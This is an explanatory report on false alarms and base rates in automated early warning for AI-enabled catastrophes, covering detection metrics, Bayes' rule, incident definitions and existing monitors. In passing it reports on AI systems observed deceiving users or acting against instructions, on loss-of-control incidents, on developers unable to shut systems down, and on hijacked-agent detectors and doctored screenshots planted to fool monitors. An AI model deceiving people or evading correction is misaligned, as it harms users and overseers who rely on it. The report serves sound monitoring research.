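# False alarms and base rates in automated early warning for AI-enabled catastrophes

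## What an early warning system does and how its errors are counted

An early warning system for AI-enabled catastrophes is software that reads large volumes of news, social media posts and other reports and picks out the few that may signal a disaster. An AI-enabled catastrophe is mass harm in which an AI system is a substantial cause or tool, whether through misuse, malfunction or action outside human control. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now do much of the reading. These systems mostly look for precursors, which are smaller events that may lead to a catastrophe or show that one is becoming possible. Health agencies, tsunami centres and the US military have run warning systems for other dangers for decades, and designers can learn a good deal from their records.

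Any of these systems can produce mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is rare, even if it is very accurate. Suppose a monitor sorts 100,000 reports, ten of which describe a real precursor, and classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It will flag nearly all of the ten, but also about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless reports, so only about 1% of the flagged reports will describe a real precursor. The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, meaning how often the target event occurs among all the items or periods examined, as much as on the quality of the software. Bayes' rule gives the general formula for calculating this share.

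### From report to alert

Flagging a report is only an early step in a warning system. Systems for very different dangers follow much the same steps: collect information, sort it, verify whatever looks serious, assess the danger, alert the people who can do something about it, act, and review the result.

In an invented example, a few posts claim that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, has switched off the pumps at a water utility. Software collects the posts, merges duplicates and removes jokes. An analyst calls the utility to find out whether the pumps stopped and whether the agent stopped them. If so, someone assesses how many other utilities run the same agent and what would happen if their pumps stopped too. The analysts may then alert those utilities, which disconnect the agent. Months later, the analysts check whether the alert was right and whether it arrived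 in time to help.

The vocabulary for these steps comes largely from public health. *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014), the World Health Organization's (WHO) guidance for national health authorities, deals mainly with event-based surveillance, which means searching news, rumours and other unstructured reports for events that may threaten the public. WHO divides triage, or sorting, into two steps. Analysts filter out duplicates and irrelevant items, then select from the rest according to national priorities, which excludes, for example, a mild disease that occurs every year in that season. Each remaining item is called a signal and is still unverified. To verify it, analysts go back to the original source, look for additional sources or send investigators, which weeds out hoaxes and false rumours. WHO reserves "alert" for something that has passed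 verification and a risk assessment and that requires an investigation, a response or a communication.

A wrong signal takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a wrong alert may lead someone outside the system to shut down a plant or evacuate a town, and may make that person slower to respond the next time. A system can therefore tolerate many wrong signals but only a few wrong alerts, so anyone counting errors has to say which step they are counting. If the posts about the water utility are a hoax and the analyst finds this out by phone, the sorting software has made an error, but the system as a whole has not raised a false alarm.

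### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silence

A decision whether to warn has four possible outcomes. If the system warned, the event either came (a hit) or did not (a false alarm). If the system gave no warning, the event either came (a miss) or did not (a correct silence). The counts below come from the tornado forecasts that John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made in 1884. *Finley Tornados*, from the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR), reproduces them.

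| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 misses | 2,680 correct silences |

Finley was right in 96.6% of these forecasts. A critic pointed out that anyone could reach 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time, which would of course have warned nobody. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for rare events because the correct silences dominate it, and CAWCR cautions against it for that reason in its guide to checking forecasts. Four other measures are more informative:

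- Sensitivity is the share of real target events that the system flags, or hits divided by hits plus misses. Finley caught 28 tornadoes out of 51, which is 55%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags, or false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct silences. For Finley that is 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. Specificity, a term common in medicine, is one minus this.
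- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged items that are real target events, or hits divided by hits plus false alarms. Finley's was 28 out of 100.
- The false alarm ratio is the share of alerts that prove false, here 72 out of 100. At the same step of the chain it is always one minus PPV.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate measure how the system responded when an event did or did not occur. PPV and the false alarm ratio measure how often its warnings came true, which is what a recipient wants to know, but they depend heavily on the base rate. If tornadoes had been ten times rarer and Finley equally skilful, his sensitivity and false positive rate would have been the same, but his PPV would have been much lower.

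None of these numbers means much alone. A system can achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging everything, or a perfect false positive rate by flagging nothing, so CAWCR advises reading sensitivity (which meteorologists call the hit rate) together with the false alarm ratio. A high false alarm ratio is not necessarily a failure. When missing a rare event would have very serious consequences, CAWCR accepts that forecasters may be justified in deliberately forecasting it too often, as with fog at airports.

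Misses are the hardest of the four outcomes to count. A forecaster who misses a tornado will usually hear about it, but when a monitor misses a precursor to an AI catastrophe, the error may go unnoticed because the precursor may do little harm. Without a count of misses, nobody can calculate the system's sensitivity.

People use "false alarm rate" for two different quantities. CAWCR uses it for the false positive rate, which is 2.6% in Finley's case. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on tornado warnings, used it for the false alarm ratio, which is 72% in Finley's case. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), a correction by the same authors, includes a survey of the American Meteorological Society's journals. Of the 26 articles that used the terms between 2001 and 2007, 10 did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The correction suggests "probability of false detection"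 and "probability of false alarm" as replacements, but radar engineers use "probability of false alarm" for the false positive rate.

A vendor's claim of a "1% false alarm rate" could mean that 1% of the monitor's alerts are wrong, or that the monitor flags 1% of harmless reports. In the second case, if 100,000 reports included ten real precursors, about 99% of the alerts would be false. Buyers should therefore ask for the formula used to calculate the rate.

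### Warning systems with long records

Disease surveillance is the field that most closely resembles AI incident monitoring, because both depend on reading what people write. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a Canadian government system dating from the late 1990s, scans news in nine languages for health threats, and human analysts judge what it finds. ProMED, run by the International Society for Infectious Diseases, began in 1994 as an email list on which expert moderators review outbreak reports and pass them on. HealthMap, from a team at Boston Children's Hospital, relies more on software, which gathers online reports of disease and places them on a map. Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a WHO-led platform, collects public information that analysts in many governments and international bodies search together.

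According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021), GPHIN picked up the outbreak that became COVID-19 from a newspaper article on 30 December 2019, about when comparable systems did. The panel saw no evidence that GPHIN could have done so earlier. However, it found that GPHIN had only weak links to the agency's risk assessment, the step that turns a signal into a judgement about what to do. Better detection alone would not have fixed those links.

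For tsunamis, the two main records come from the US government's Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii and the Japan Meteorological Agency. Both use seismometers to judge whether an earthquake is likely to cause a dangerous wave, and sea-level gauges to see whether one has formed. The US missile warning system uses satellites to detect the heat of a rocket launch and radars to track the object in flight. Its crews have minutes to decide whether an attack is under way, while an epidemiologist may have days to assess a possible outbreak.

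### Who monitors AI incidents already

Several organisations already do part of this work automatically. The most established is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a pipeline that runs daily on news from Event Registry, a service that groups articles about the same event. Language models sort the groups into incidents (an AI system has led to actual harm), hazards (an AI system plausibly could lead to harm) and everything else. A small model discards the obviously irrelevant groups, and a larger one checks the rest. The pipeline handles events from one to four days back so that press coverage has time to build up. This delay is sensible for a statistical record but slow for a warning. The OECD says it does not independently verify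 the news reports. The monitor covers the collecting, sorting and publishing steps of the chain.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, uses social media posts instead. In *Scheming in the wild*, its researchers Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that databases built on news favour dramatic incidents over technical ones and can lag by weeks. They collected posts on X that included a screenshot or shared link of a conversation with an AI system, and used language models to find those in which the system appeared to deceive its user or act against instructions. People then read the highest-scoring cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the method could support emergency response in future. The centre also manages the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds and which uses the same kind of post, according to The News International's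 *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

Sentinel, a team of forecasters, watches for large-scale catastrophes of all kinds. Language models first filter millions of news items a week, and the forecasters then publish probabilities for the remaining items in a newsletter, so the team's work extends as far as assessment. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, is a borderline case of an early warning system. Its roundup for February to April 2026 still described an editor's own news searches and asked readers for submissions (AI Incident Database, 2026). In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) used a language model to classify the archive's reports and rate the severity of the harm, but this only sorts incidents already reported.

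### Where AI incidents differ

AI incidents have no agreed equivalent of the seismometer, which registers an earthquake whether or not anyone writes about it, or of the laboratory blood test. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report on cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, found no clear consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes borrowing the "indications and warning" method from intelligence agencies. That is still a proposal, and Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) argued in December that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

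For now, the public monitors rely on what people choose to post or print, but this may change. WHO describes how event-based surveillance can mature. For example, ad hoc reports of heat waves could give way to systematic weather data with fixed thresholds. AI developers' own logs might one day serve the same purpose as the weather data.

The base rate also changes much faster than that of large tsunamis, which is roughly constant over any period a planner cares about. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026, close to a fivefold rise, while the number of posts that passed their first screening rose only 1.7-fold. The Loss of Control Observatory then logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double its June total. These figures imply either that the count dropped in the spring and recovered or that the counting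 method changed. They also can't distinguish worse behaviour by AI systems from wider use of them. Whatever the cause, a PPV measured in March may be badly wrong by August.

Adversarial noise consists of false or misleading reports that someone plants to trigger, swamp or discredit a warning system. Shaffer Shane and colleagues put doctored screenshots first on their list of ways their data could mislead. Their main defence is a prompt that tells the language model to mark down implausible evidence, and they concede that some fakes may get through. Disease monitors also receive hoaxes, though a pathogen does not deliberately conceal an outbreak. Missile warning is the one older system built with a capable enemy in mind, but that enemy has to deceive satellites and radars, whereas deceiving a monitor that reads X takes only an account and a convincing screenshot.

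## Deciding what to warn about and estimating how often it happens

The designers of a warning system have to write down which events it should detect before anyone can count its hits and misses. Their definition also sets the base rate. A system meant to detect any harm involving AI will find several cases a day, while one meant to detect only mass deaths may go years without finding any.

### Writing a definition that two people would apply alike

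"Serious AI incidents" is too vague a target, because two analysts could read the same report and reasonably disagree about whether it describes one. A workable definition specifies the type of harm, its size, the part AI played and the time window. For example, the target could be "an event that began in the past 30 days, in which an AI system's output or action was a necessary step, and which killed or seriously injured at least ten people or cut off water, power or emergency services to at least 10,000 people for six hours."

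Under that definition, if the AI agent that switched off a water utility's pumps left 40,000 customers without water for eight hours, both analysts should say yes. If an operator restarted the pumps after 20 minutes, both should say no, however alarming they find the story. The incident may still deserve attention as a near miss, but the designers need a separate definition for near misses.

Severity ratings are easier to agree on when they rest on quantities. The tool that Mylius built for the AI Incident Database rates severity in ten categories, including physical harm, infrastructure damage and privacy infringement. In spot checks, its ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents. These differences were more common in categories that depend on the wording of the reports than in those with quantities to check.

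AI's role in an incident is harder to establish. In November 2025 Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Nobody has confirmed that AI helped, and the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) discarded the case when they tested their proposed rules on it in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. The same rules let assessors keep an unclear case open during an investigation, so another team could defensibly have kept it. A looser test, such as whether the suspect used AI, would settle more cases quickly, but a growing share of all crimes will meet it as chatbots become ordinary tools.

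The time window stops an analyst from counting an old event again when a newspaper reports on it later. It works badly for harms with no clear start. Gomez and colleagues also looked at OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An analyst could count that as one event or as half a million, so the definition also has to specify what counts as one event.

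Designers can test a definition by having two people apply it separately to the same past reports. The share of reports on which they agree is a misleading score when the target is rare, for the same reason that accuracy flattered Finley's tornado forecasts. Suppose each analyst flags five reports out of 100, but only two of the five are the same. They agree on 94 reports, nearly all of them obvious rejections. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

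kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each flag 5% at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa here is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Even careful reviewers can disagree about severity. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents using the same written instructions. Their weighted kappa for severity, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31, or "fair" on the usual scale. Ten incidents give only a rough figure, but a designer should expect to rewrite a definition several times.

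### The OECD's definitions and a stricter proposal

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to property, communities or the environment, or a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

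Neither definition sets a minimum size, and "plausibly" is a broad standard. In September 2026 the OECD monitor listed a warning from China's minister of state security about AI threats. It also had an entry for a man charged in Singapore over an AI-made picture of a crocodile, and it classed a news story in which Anthropic warned of existential risks from its own AI as a hazard. That breadth suits an archive, but anyone who received all of these as warnings would soon stop reading them. The monitor's methodology gives two figures for how many of 1,000 daily AI-related events count as incidents or hazards, about 10 in one passage and about 30 in another, or 1% to 3%.

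Gomez and colleagues set a much higher bar, because their question is when an incident needs an international response. Their assessors check that AI was a causal factor and then apply three immediate triggers. If none applies, they look for related incidents with the same root cause and judge the combined harm of the group. The incidents must fall within about 30 days of each other if the cause is technical, such as a shared model, about 60 days if it is a similar pattern of use, and about 90 days if different models have started to behave in the same way. The thresholds are:

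| Test | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate trigger | An AI system gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Escalate |
| Immediate trigger | Someone takes the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a model that would greatly help misusers, and nobody has confirmed containment | Escalate |
| Immediate trigger | The developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down the system | Escalate |
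| Severity | Harm in any one category reaches Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale | Escalate |
| Spread | Two or more countries have confirmed harm, or harm is spreading across borders and is irreversible or needs action abroad to contain | Escalate |
| Permanence | Irreversible harm in one country has consequences for others | Escalate |
| Near miss | A narrowly averted event would have reached Level 4 or 5, and its cause could affect other developers or countries | Alert |

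Here "alert" means sharing information or offering support, which is less than a full international mobilisation.

Most of these thresholds leave less to judgement than "plausibly", but the severity levels still need numbers. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a slide presentation from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, gives figures for a closely related scale: 1 to 99 deaths is Level 3, 100 to a million is Level 4, and more than a million is Level 5. Gomez and colleagues describe Level 5 in words, as widespread and potentially irreversible harm "including death". An incident that killed 60 people would be Level 3 by Thompson's figures but might be Level 5 on a literal reading of Gomez and colleagues' description. It would also exceed the threshold in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion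 in property damage.

Gomez and colleagues tried their rules on ten real cases, of which five escalated, two led to alerts and three dropped out. Grouping mattered in the case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose users made sexualised images of real people without consent, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak. Each image fell below the threshold, but the images crossed it when counted together. The military case is less convincing. Gomez and colleagues dropped Israel's reported use of AI to select targets because it was military, although their written rules exclude no field of activity and they put its severity at Level 5. They picked the ten cases to cover awkward types, so the five escalations can't be used to estimate how often incidents would escalate in practice.

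### Looking for precursors as well as catastrophes

A monitor that looked only for completed catastrophes would be of little use. By the time hundreds of people have died, the news is public and it is too late for an early warning. Its designers would also have few or no past examples to tune it on.

Gomez and colleagues add another reason, which is that a developer that discovers the theft of a model's weights can't see what the thieves do next. If the rules require confirmed harm, as most triggers in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act do, the developer has nothing to report until someone else has been harmed.

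Designers can handle this by giving each tier of severity its own definition. Take an invented monitor, the example monitor, that sorts news and posts into 10,000 event clusters a day, each cluster being a group of reports about one event. Its tiers might be:

| Tier | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A catastrophe: at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with AI a necessary step | Attackers use AI agents to shut down a region's hospitals, and 200 patients die |
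| 2 | A severe precursor: one of the immediate triggers above, or a near miss that would have reached tier 1 | Thieves copy the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon |
| 3 | A pattern: three or more smaller incidents with one root cause within 30 days | Agents built on the same model switch off equipment at three utilities |

Suppose tiers 2 and 3 together produce 10 real precursors a year. The monitor sorts 3.65 million clusters a year, so the base rate is about one in 365,000. The OECD's rate of 1% to 3% is thousands of times higher, partly because its pipeline starts with events that already mention AI and partly because its definitions are broad.

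Most precursors will not lead to a catastrophe, so a correct tier 2 alert can look like a false alarm to someone who expected a disaster. The alert therefore has to state its tier. The choice of precursors is also partly guesswork, and the monitor could be tracking the wrong small events. Seismologists know which earthquakes cause tsunamis because they have many of both to compare, but nobody has yet watched an AI system's small failures grow into mass harm.

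### Estimating a rate when nothing has happened

Suppose nobody has recorded a tier 1 event in three years, or 156 weeks. The weekly probability could still be well above zero. If it is p in every week, and the weeks are independent, the chance of 156 quiet weeks in a row is (1 − p)^156. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.019, so if the weekly probability were higher than that, the chance of at least one event in the three years would have been more than 95%.

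The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n periods without an event, the 95% upper bound on the probability per period is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Here the bound is 3/156, or 1.9% a week, which is about one event a year. Counting the same three years as 1,095 days also gives a bound of about one event a year. A designer would need 300 years without an event to bring the bound down to one event a century.

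The result is an upper bound and a poor estimate of the base rate. A designer who used 1.9% a week would be assuming about one catastrophe a year.

The rule also assumes that the probability stays constant, which is hard to defend while AI systems are becoming more capable and more widely used. Suppose instead that the rate doubles every year. After three quiet years, the bound on the expected number of events over the whole period is still about three, but it is now split into 0.4 for the first year, 0.9 for the second and 1.7 for the third. The bound for the coming year is then about 3.4 events instead of one. A designer who thinks that only the past six months resemble the present has only 26 quiet weeks of data, which give a bound of 11.5% a week.

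The count of zero tier 1 events depends on the definition. Thompson's slides quote one expert's estimate that AI-enhanced drones have already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. If the definition covers military use and that estimate is roughly right, tier 1 events have already happened and the rule of three does not apply.

### Reference classes and expert forecasts

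A designer can also start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the target that their frequency is a guide to it. For the example monitor, one candidate is the Loss of Control Observatory's collection of posts about misbehaving AI systems. The Observatory recorded 306 cases in July 2026 and 1,664 in the year so far, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. At July's pace, ten precursors a year would be about one case in 370. To check that share, someone would have to read a random sample of cases, and 1,000 cases would contain only about three precursors.

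Companies' own records give a very different picture. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites a September 2026 report by the news site Axios that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security episodes involving their own systems, most of which were not known to have caused real-world harm. These records might make a better reference class than public posts because companies can see episodes that nobody posts about, but the operator of a public monitor does not have them.

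For tier 1, where there are few comparable past events, the alternative is to ask experts. In a survey reported in Thompson's slides, more than 270 experts assessed the harms they expected from AI between 2025 and 2030. For each of the three risks they ranked highest, including the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons development, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at between 7% and 22%. A catastrophic outcome (Level 5) means more than a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or more, or civilisation-scale damage. Spread evenly over the five years, that chance is roughly 1.4% to 5% a year.

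Years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about such forecasts. If the true probability were 5% a year, three years without one would still be 86% likely. Checking the forecasts for internal consistency reveals more. The same experts gave each of 24 risks a greater than 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, even with practical safeguards in place. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be at least 71%. Either the experts expect something close to that, or the risks overlap heavily, or the survey inflated small probabilities.

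Relying on any one of these methods would be unwise. A designer can take a low, a middle and a high rate from forecasts and reference classes, discard any that exceed the rule-of-three bound for a defensible period, and use the remaining range in every later calculation.

### Why growth in counts is not growth in risk

Public counts of AI incidents are rising. The AI Incident Database added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July 2026, based on the numbering in Atherton (2026), *AI Incident Roundup*, and the other quarterly posts in that series. The numbering had reached 1697 by September 2026, when the OECD monitor held about 17,600 incidents and hazards.

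*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* separates three things that any such count mixes together. This 2026 paper names them as the tendency of people to notice and report incidents, the scale on which people use AI, and the frequency of harm per unit of use. In effect:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If AI use doubles, the share of incidents that are recorded rises from 10% to 15%, and incidents per use fall by a third, then the number of recorded incidents doubles even though each use has become safer.

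The share of incidents that get recorded depends on who searches for them. Atherton explains that the 148 additions came partly from older reporting and include a cluster from Kosovo. In the previous quarter, the editor had been searching Balkan news for incidents that the AI Incident Database had missed. Some of the increase from 109 to 148 therefore comes from the editor's searches.

Incident reports can attract media coverage, which prompts more people to look for incidents and report them, and so raises the next count. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, describe how a blog post on the database's site called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline cited a "study" for the claim that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

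Reporting lag has the opposite effect and makes recent months look too quiet. Among the self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues took from the database, the average delay before a report was 170 days, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. A designer who compares last month with the same month a year ago will therefore tend to underestimate growth in self-driving incidents much more than growth in deepfakes. The database's totals for earlier years are also still being revised, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

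Scale of use is the hardest factor to adjust for, because there is little published data on how much people use AI systems. The OECD instead divides the number of incidents by the volume of AI news. According to its monitor's website, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, but the OECD (2026) team described the share as stable in a January presentation. This share doesn't measure harm per use, since it would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI products and stock prices.

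However, a warning system's designer should not adjust for every factor. If use doubles while harm per use stays the same, twice as many real precursors occur, and the monitor has to find them. Only the change in the share recorded is an artefact, and even that matters, because extra coverage gives the monitor more clusters to sort.

### Treating AI incidents like an epidemic

Epidemiologists have long had to work with late and incomplete counts, and they often classify an outbreak by phase when they cannot measure it precisely. Abraham and colleagues, whose study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, tried the same with AI incidents. They defined six phases:

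1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has noticed one.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic and infrequent relative to use.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: incidents settle at a high level.
5. Endemic, mitigated: incidents continue at a lower rate and with less severe harm.
6. Rare, mitigated: controls work and incidents are few.

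Abraham and colleagues checked the method using data on self-driving cars. California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues assigned each month one phase based on the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports, and another based on the state's collision reports. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, barely better than guessing.

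This is strong evidence that counts of news stories do not track how often collisions happen, but part of the disagreement was unavoidable. The comparison covered 85 months by the paper's count, although its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The news database held no incidents in 46 of those months, while the state recorded at least one collision every month, so the two could not have matched in more than 46% of months. The sources also record different things. A scraped bumper is reported to the state but seldom makes the news, whereas a catastrophe certainly would. The result is a reason to distrust news counts as a measure of frequency, especially for minor precursors. It also undermines the rule of three wherever the "quiet" periods come from a news database, because collisions still happened in the 46 months when the database held no incidents.

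Abraham and colleagues used the mileage data to estimate harm per use. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents was flat while the number per million miles fell, so they conclude that growth in driving accounts for the incidents. But the decline in the rate had a p-value of 0.274, so one that large could easily arise by chance.

They argue that experts can identify events the statistics missed. Reading the reports with some knowledge of the industry, they picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. The evidence for this is thinner, because the same people had analysed the state's figures and no independent panel repeated the exercise. They also acknowledge that the events mark changes in how much driving took place, not in how dangerous it was.

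Their other domain was deepfakes, for which no official record exists. They used 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025, adjusted for interest in the topic on Google and for the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted series rose in March 2022 and stayed up for the remaining 43 months, whereas the raw count did not surge until 2023. The shift remained under different model settings, but the phase label depended on the rules used. The full six-phase rules put the period after March 2022 in "endemic, mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" for their main text because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk at a structural level. The incident data alone were not enough to choose between the two labels, and governments would respond to them quite differently.

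## Calculating how many alerts will be true

The example monitor sorts 3.65 million event clusters a year, and 10 of them are real precursors. To work out how many of its flags will be true, a designer also needs the software's sensitivity and false positive rate. Suppose these are 90% and 1%.

### Counting a year of flags

In a year the software flags 9 of the 10 real precursors. It also flags 1% of the 3,649,990 harmless clusters, or about 36,500. The PPV is 9 divided by 36,509, which is about 0.025%, or one real precursor in roughly 4,000 flags.

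One analyst could just about keep up with 100 flags a day, which would take a little over eight hours at five minutes each. But a real precursor would turn up only about once every 40 days, so the analyst would have to read the 4,000th flag as carefully as the first.

For a PPV of 50%, the monitor could raise only 9 false flags a year, the same as the number of true ones. That requires a false positive rate of 9 in 3.65 million, or about 2.5 per million, which is about 4,000 times lower than 1%. By the rule of three, a tester would have to run a system on about 1.2 million harmless clusters without a false flag to be 95% confident that it had reached this rate.

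Improving the software's sensitivity so that it caught all 10 precursors would raise the PPV only from 0.025% to 0.027%, whereas halving the false positive rate would almost double it. Whether 50% is the right target depends on the consequences of false alarms and misses, which the cost-loss rule used in weather forecasting takes into account.

### Bayes' rule and the odds form

Bayes' rule is the same calculation with shares in place of counts:

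PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all clusters that are real and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are harmless and flagged. With a base rate of 0.00000274, the numerator is about 0.0000025 and the denominator is about 0.01, so the chance that a flagged cluster is real is again about 0.025%.

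A version that uses odds is easier to work with by hand:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. For the example monitor it is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, so the software is 90 times as likely to flag a real precursor as a harmless cluster. Before the flag, the odds that a cluster is a real precursor are about 1 to 365,000. Multiplying by 90 gives odds of about 1 to 4,060 after the flag.

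This form separates the rarity of the event from the quality of the software, so a designer can see how good the software has to be. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, calculates that at a base rate of 1%, a PPV of 50% requires a likelihood ratio of at least 99. The example monitor would need a ratio of about 365,000 for the same PPV. The paper estimates a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that some American courts use.

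The likelihood ratio can also help a buyer choose between two tools without knowing the base rate, because the tool with the higher ratio has the higher PPV at any base rate. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models on finding made-up citations in scientific papers. If 2% of citations were fake, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would have a PPV of 4.0% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.3%. Gemini caught fewer of the fakes, but its PPV is higher because it flagged far fewer genuine citations.

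### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusions

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a site with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. The site has two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000.

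Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70% and the same false positive rate, 58% would be real. Even a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day and a PPV of about 2%, and Axelsson thought that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. He took studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants to suggest that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He therefore concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

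Axelsson then compared published test results with his requirement. Several detectors, including every one that looked for unusual behaviour in general, had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few came close to meeting the requirement, mostly those that looked for known attack patterns. He did not trust those results to hold outside the laboratory, partly because one major evaluation had varied the attacks between training and testing but, he suspected, not the harmless traffic.

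His argument depends on the choice of unit, as he acknowledged. An intruder who uses a stolen password for a week leaves far more than ten records, and a detector that examines the whole week has more evidence and a higher base rate. Because a single signal may mean little when hackers are rare, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting makes sense against an intruder who will do something else suspicious tomorrow, but it is riskier when a precursor may produce only one report before the harm.

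Better software has not solved the problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One of them had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless item about 88% of the time. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, its PPV would fall to 0.4%. Only one detector in that comparison kept its PPV above 50% when attacks were 2% of cases, and 2% is still about 7,000 times the base rate of the example monitor.

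In the same study, the detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless activity but 39% of harmless activity that looked like an attack. Its false positive rate therefore depended on the mix of the two, which Axelsson's model left out. Suppose that 5% of the example monitor's clusters are stories about AI mishaps, and that the software wrongly flags 18% of those and 0.1% of everything else. Its overall false positive rate is then about 1%. If a popular film about a rogue AI doubles the share of such stories to 10%, the rate rises to 1.9% and false flags nearly double, although neither the software nor the number of real precursors has changed.

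### Kucharski's extension to language models

In *Small hallucinations, big problems* (2025), the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski made a similar calculation for language models that search the news for unusual events. He assumed that an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a given day's reports, and that the model is wrong 1% of the time, either missing a real event or inventing one. The model would then correctly flag an event on 0.099% of days and flag one that didn't happen on 0.999% of days, so about ten flags in eleven would be false.

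The 1% came from a public ranking of how often models invent details when they summarise short documents, which is a different task from spotting events, and Kucharski called the assumption optimistic. He also allowed only one chance of error per day, which is generous because the example monitor has 10,000, one for each cluster. At a 1% error rate per cluster, it would raise about 100 false flags a day and would practically never have a day without one.

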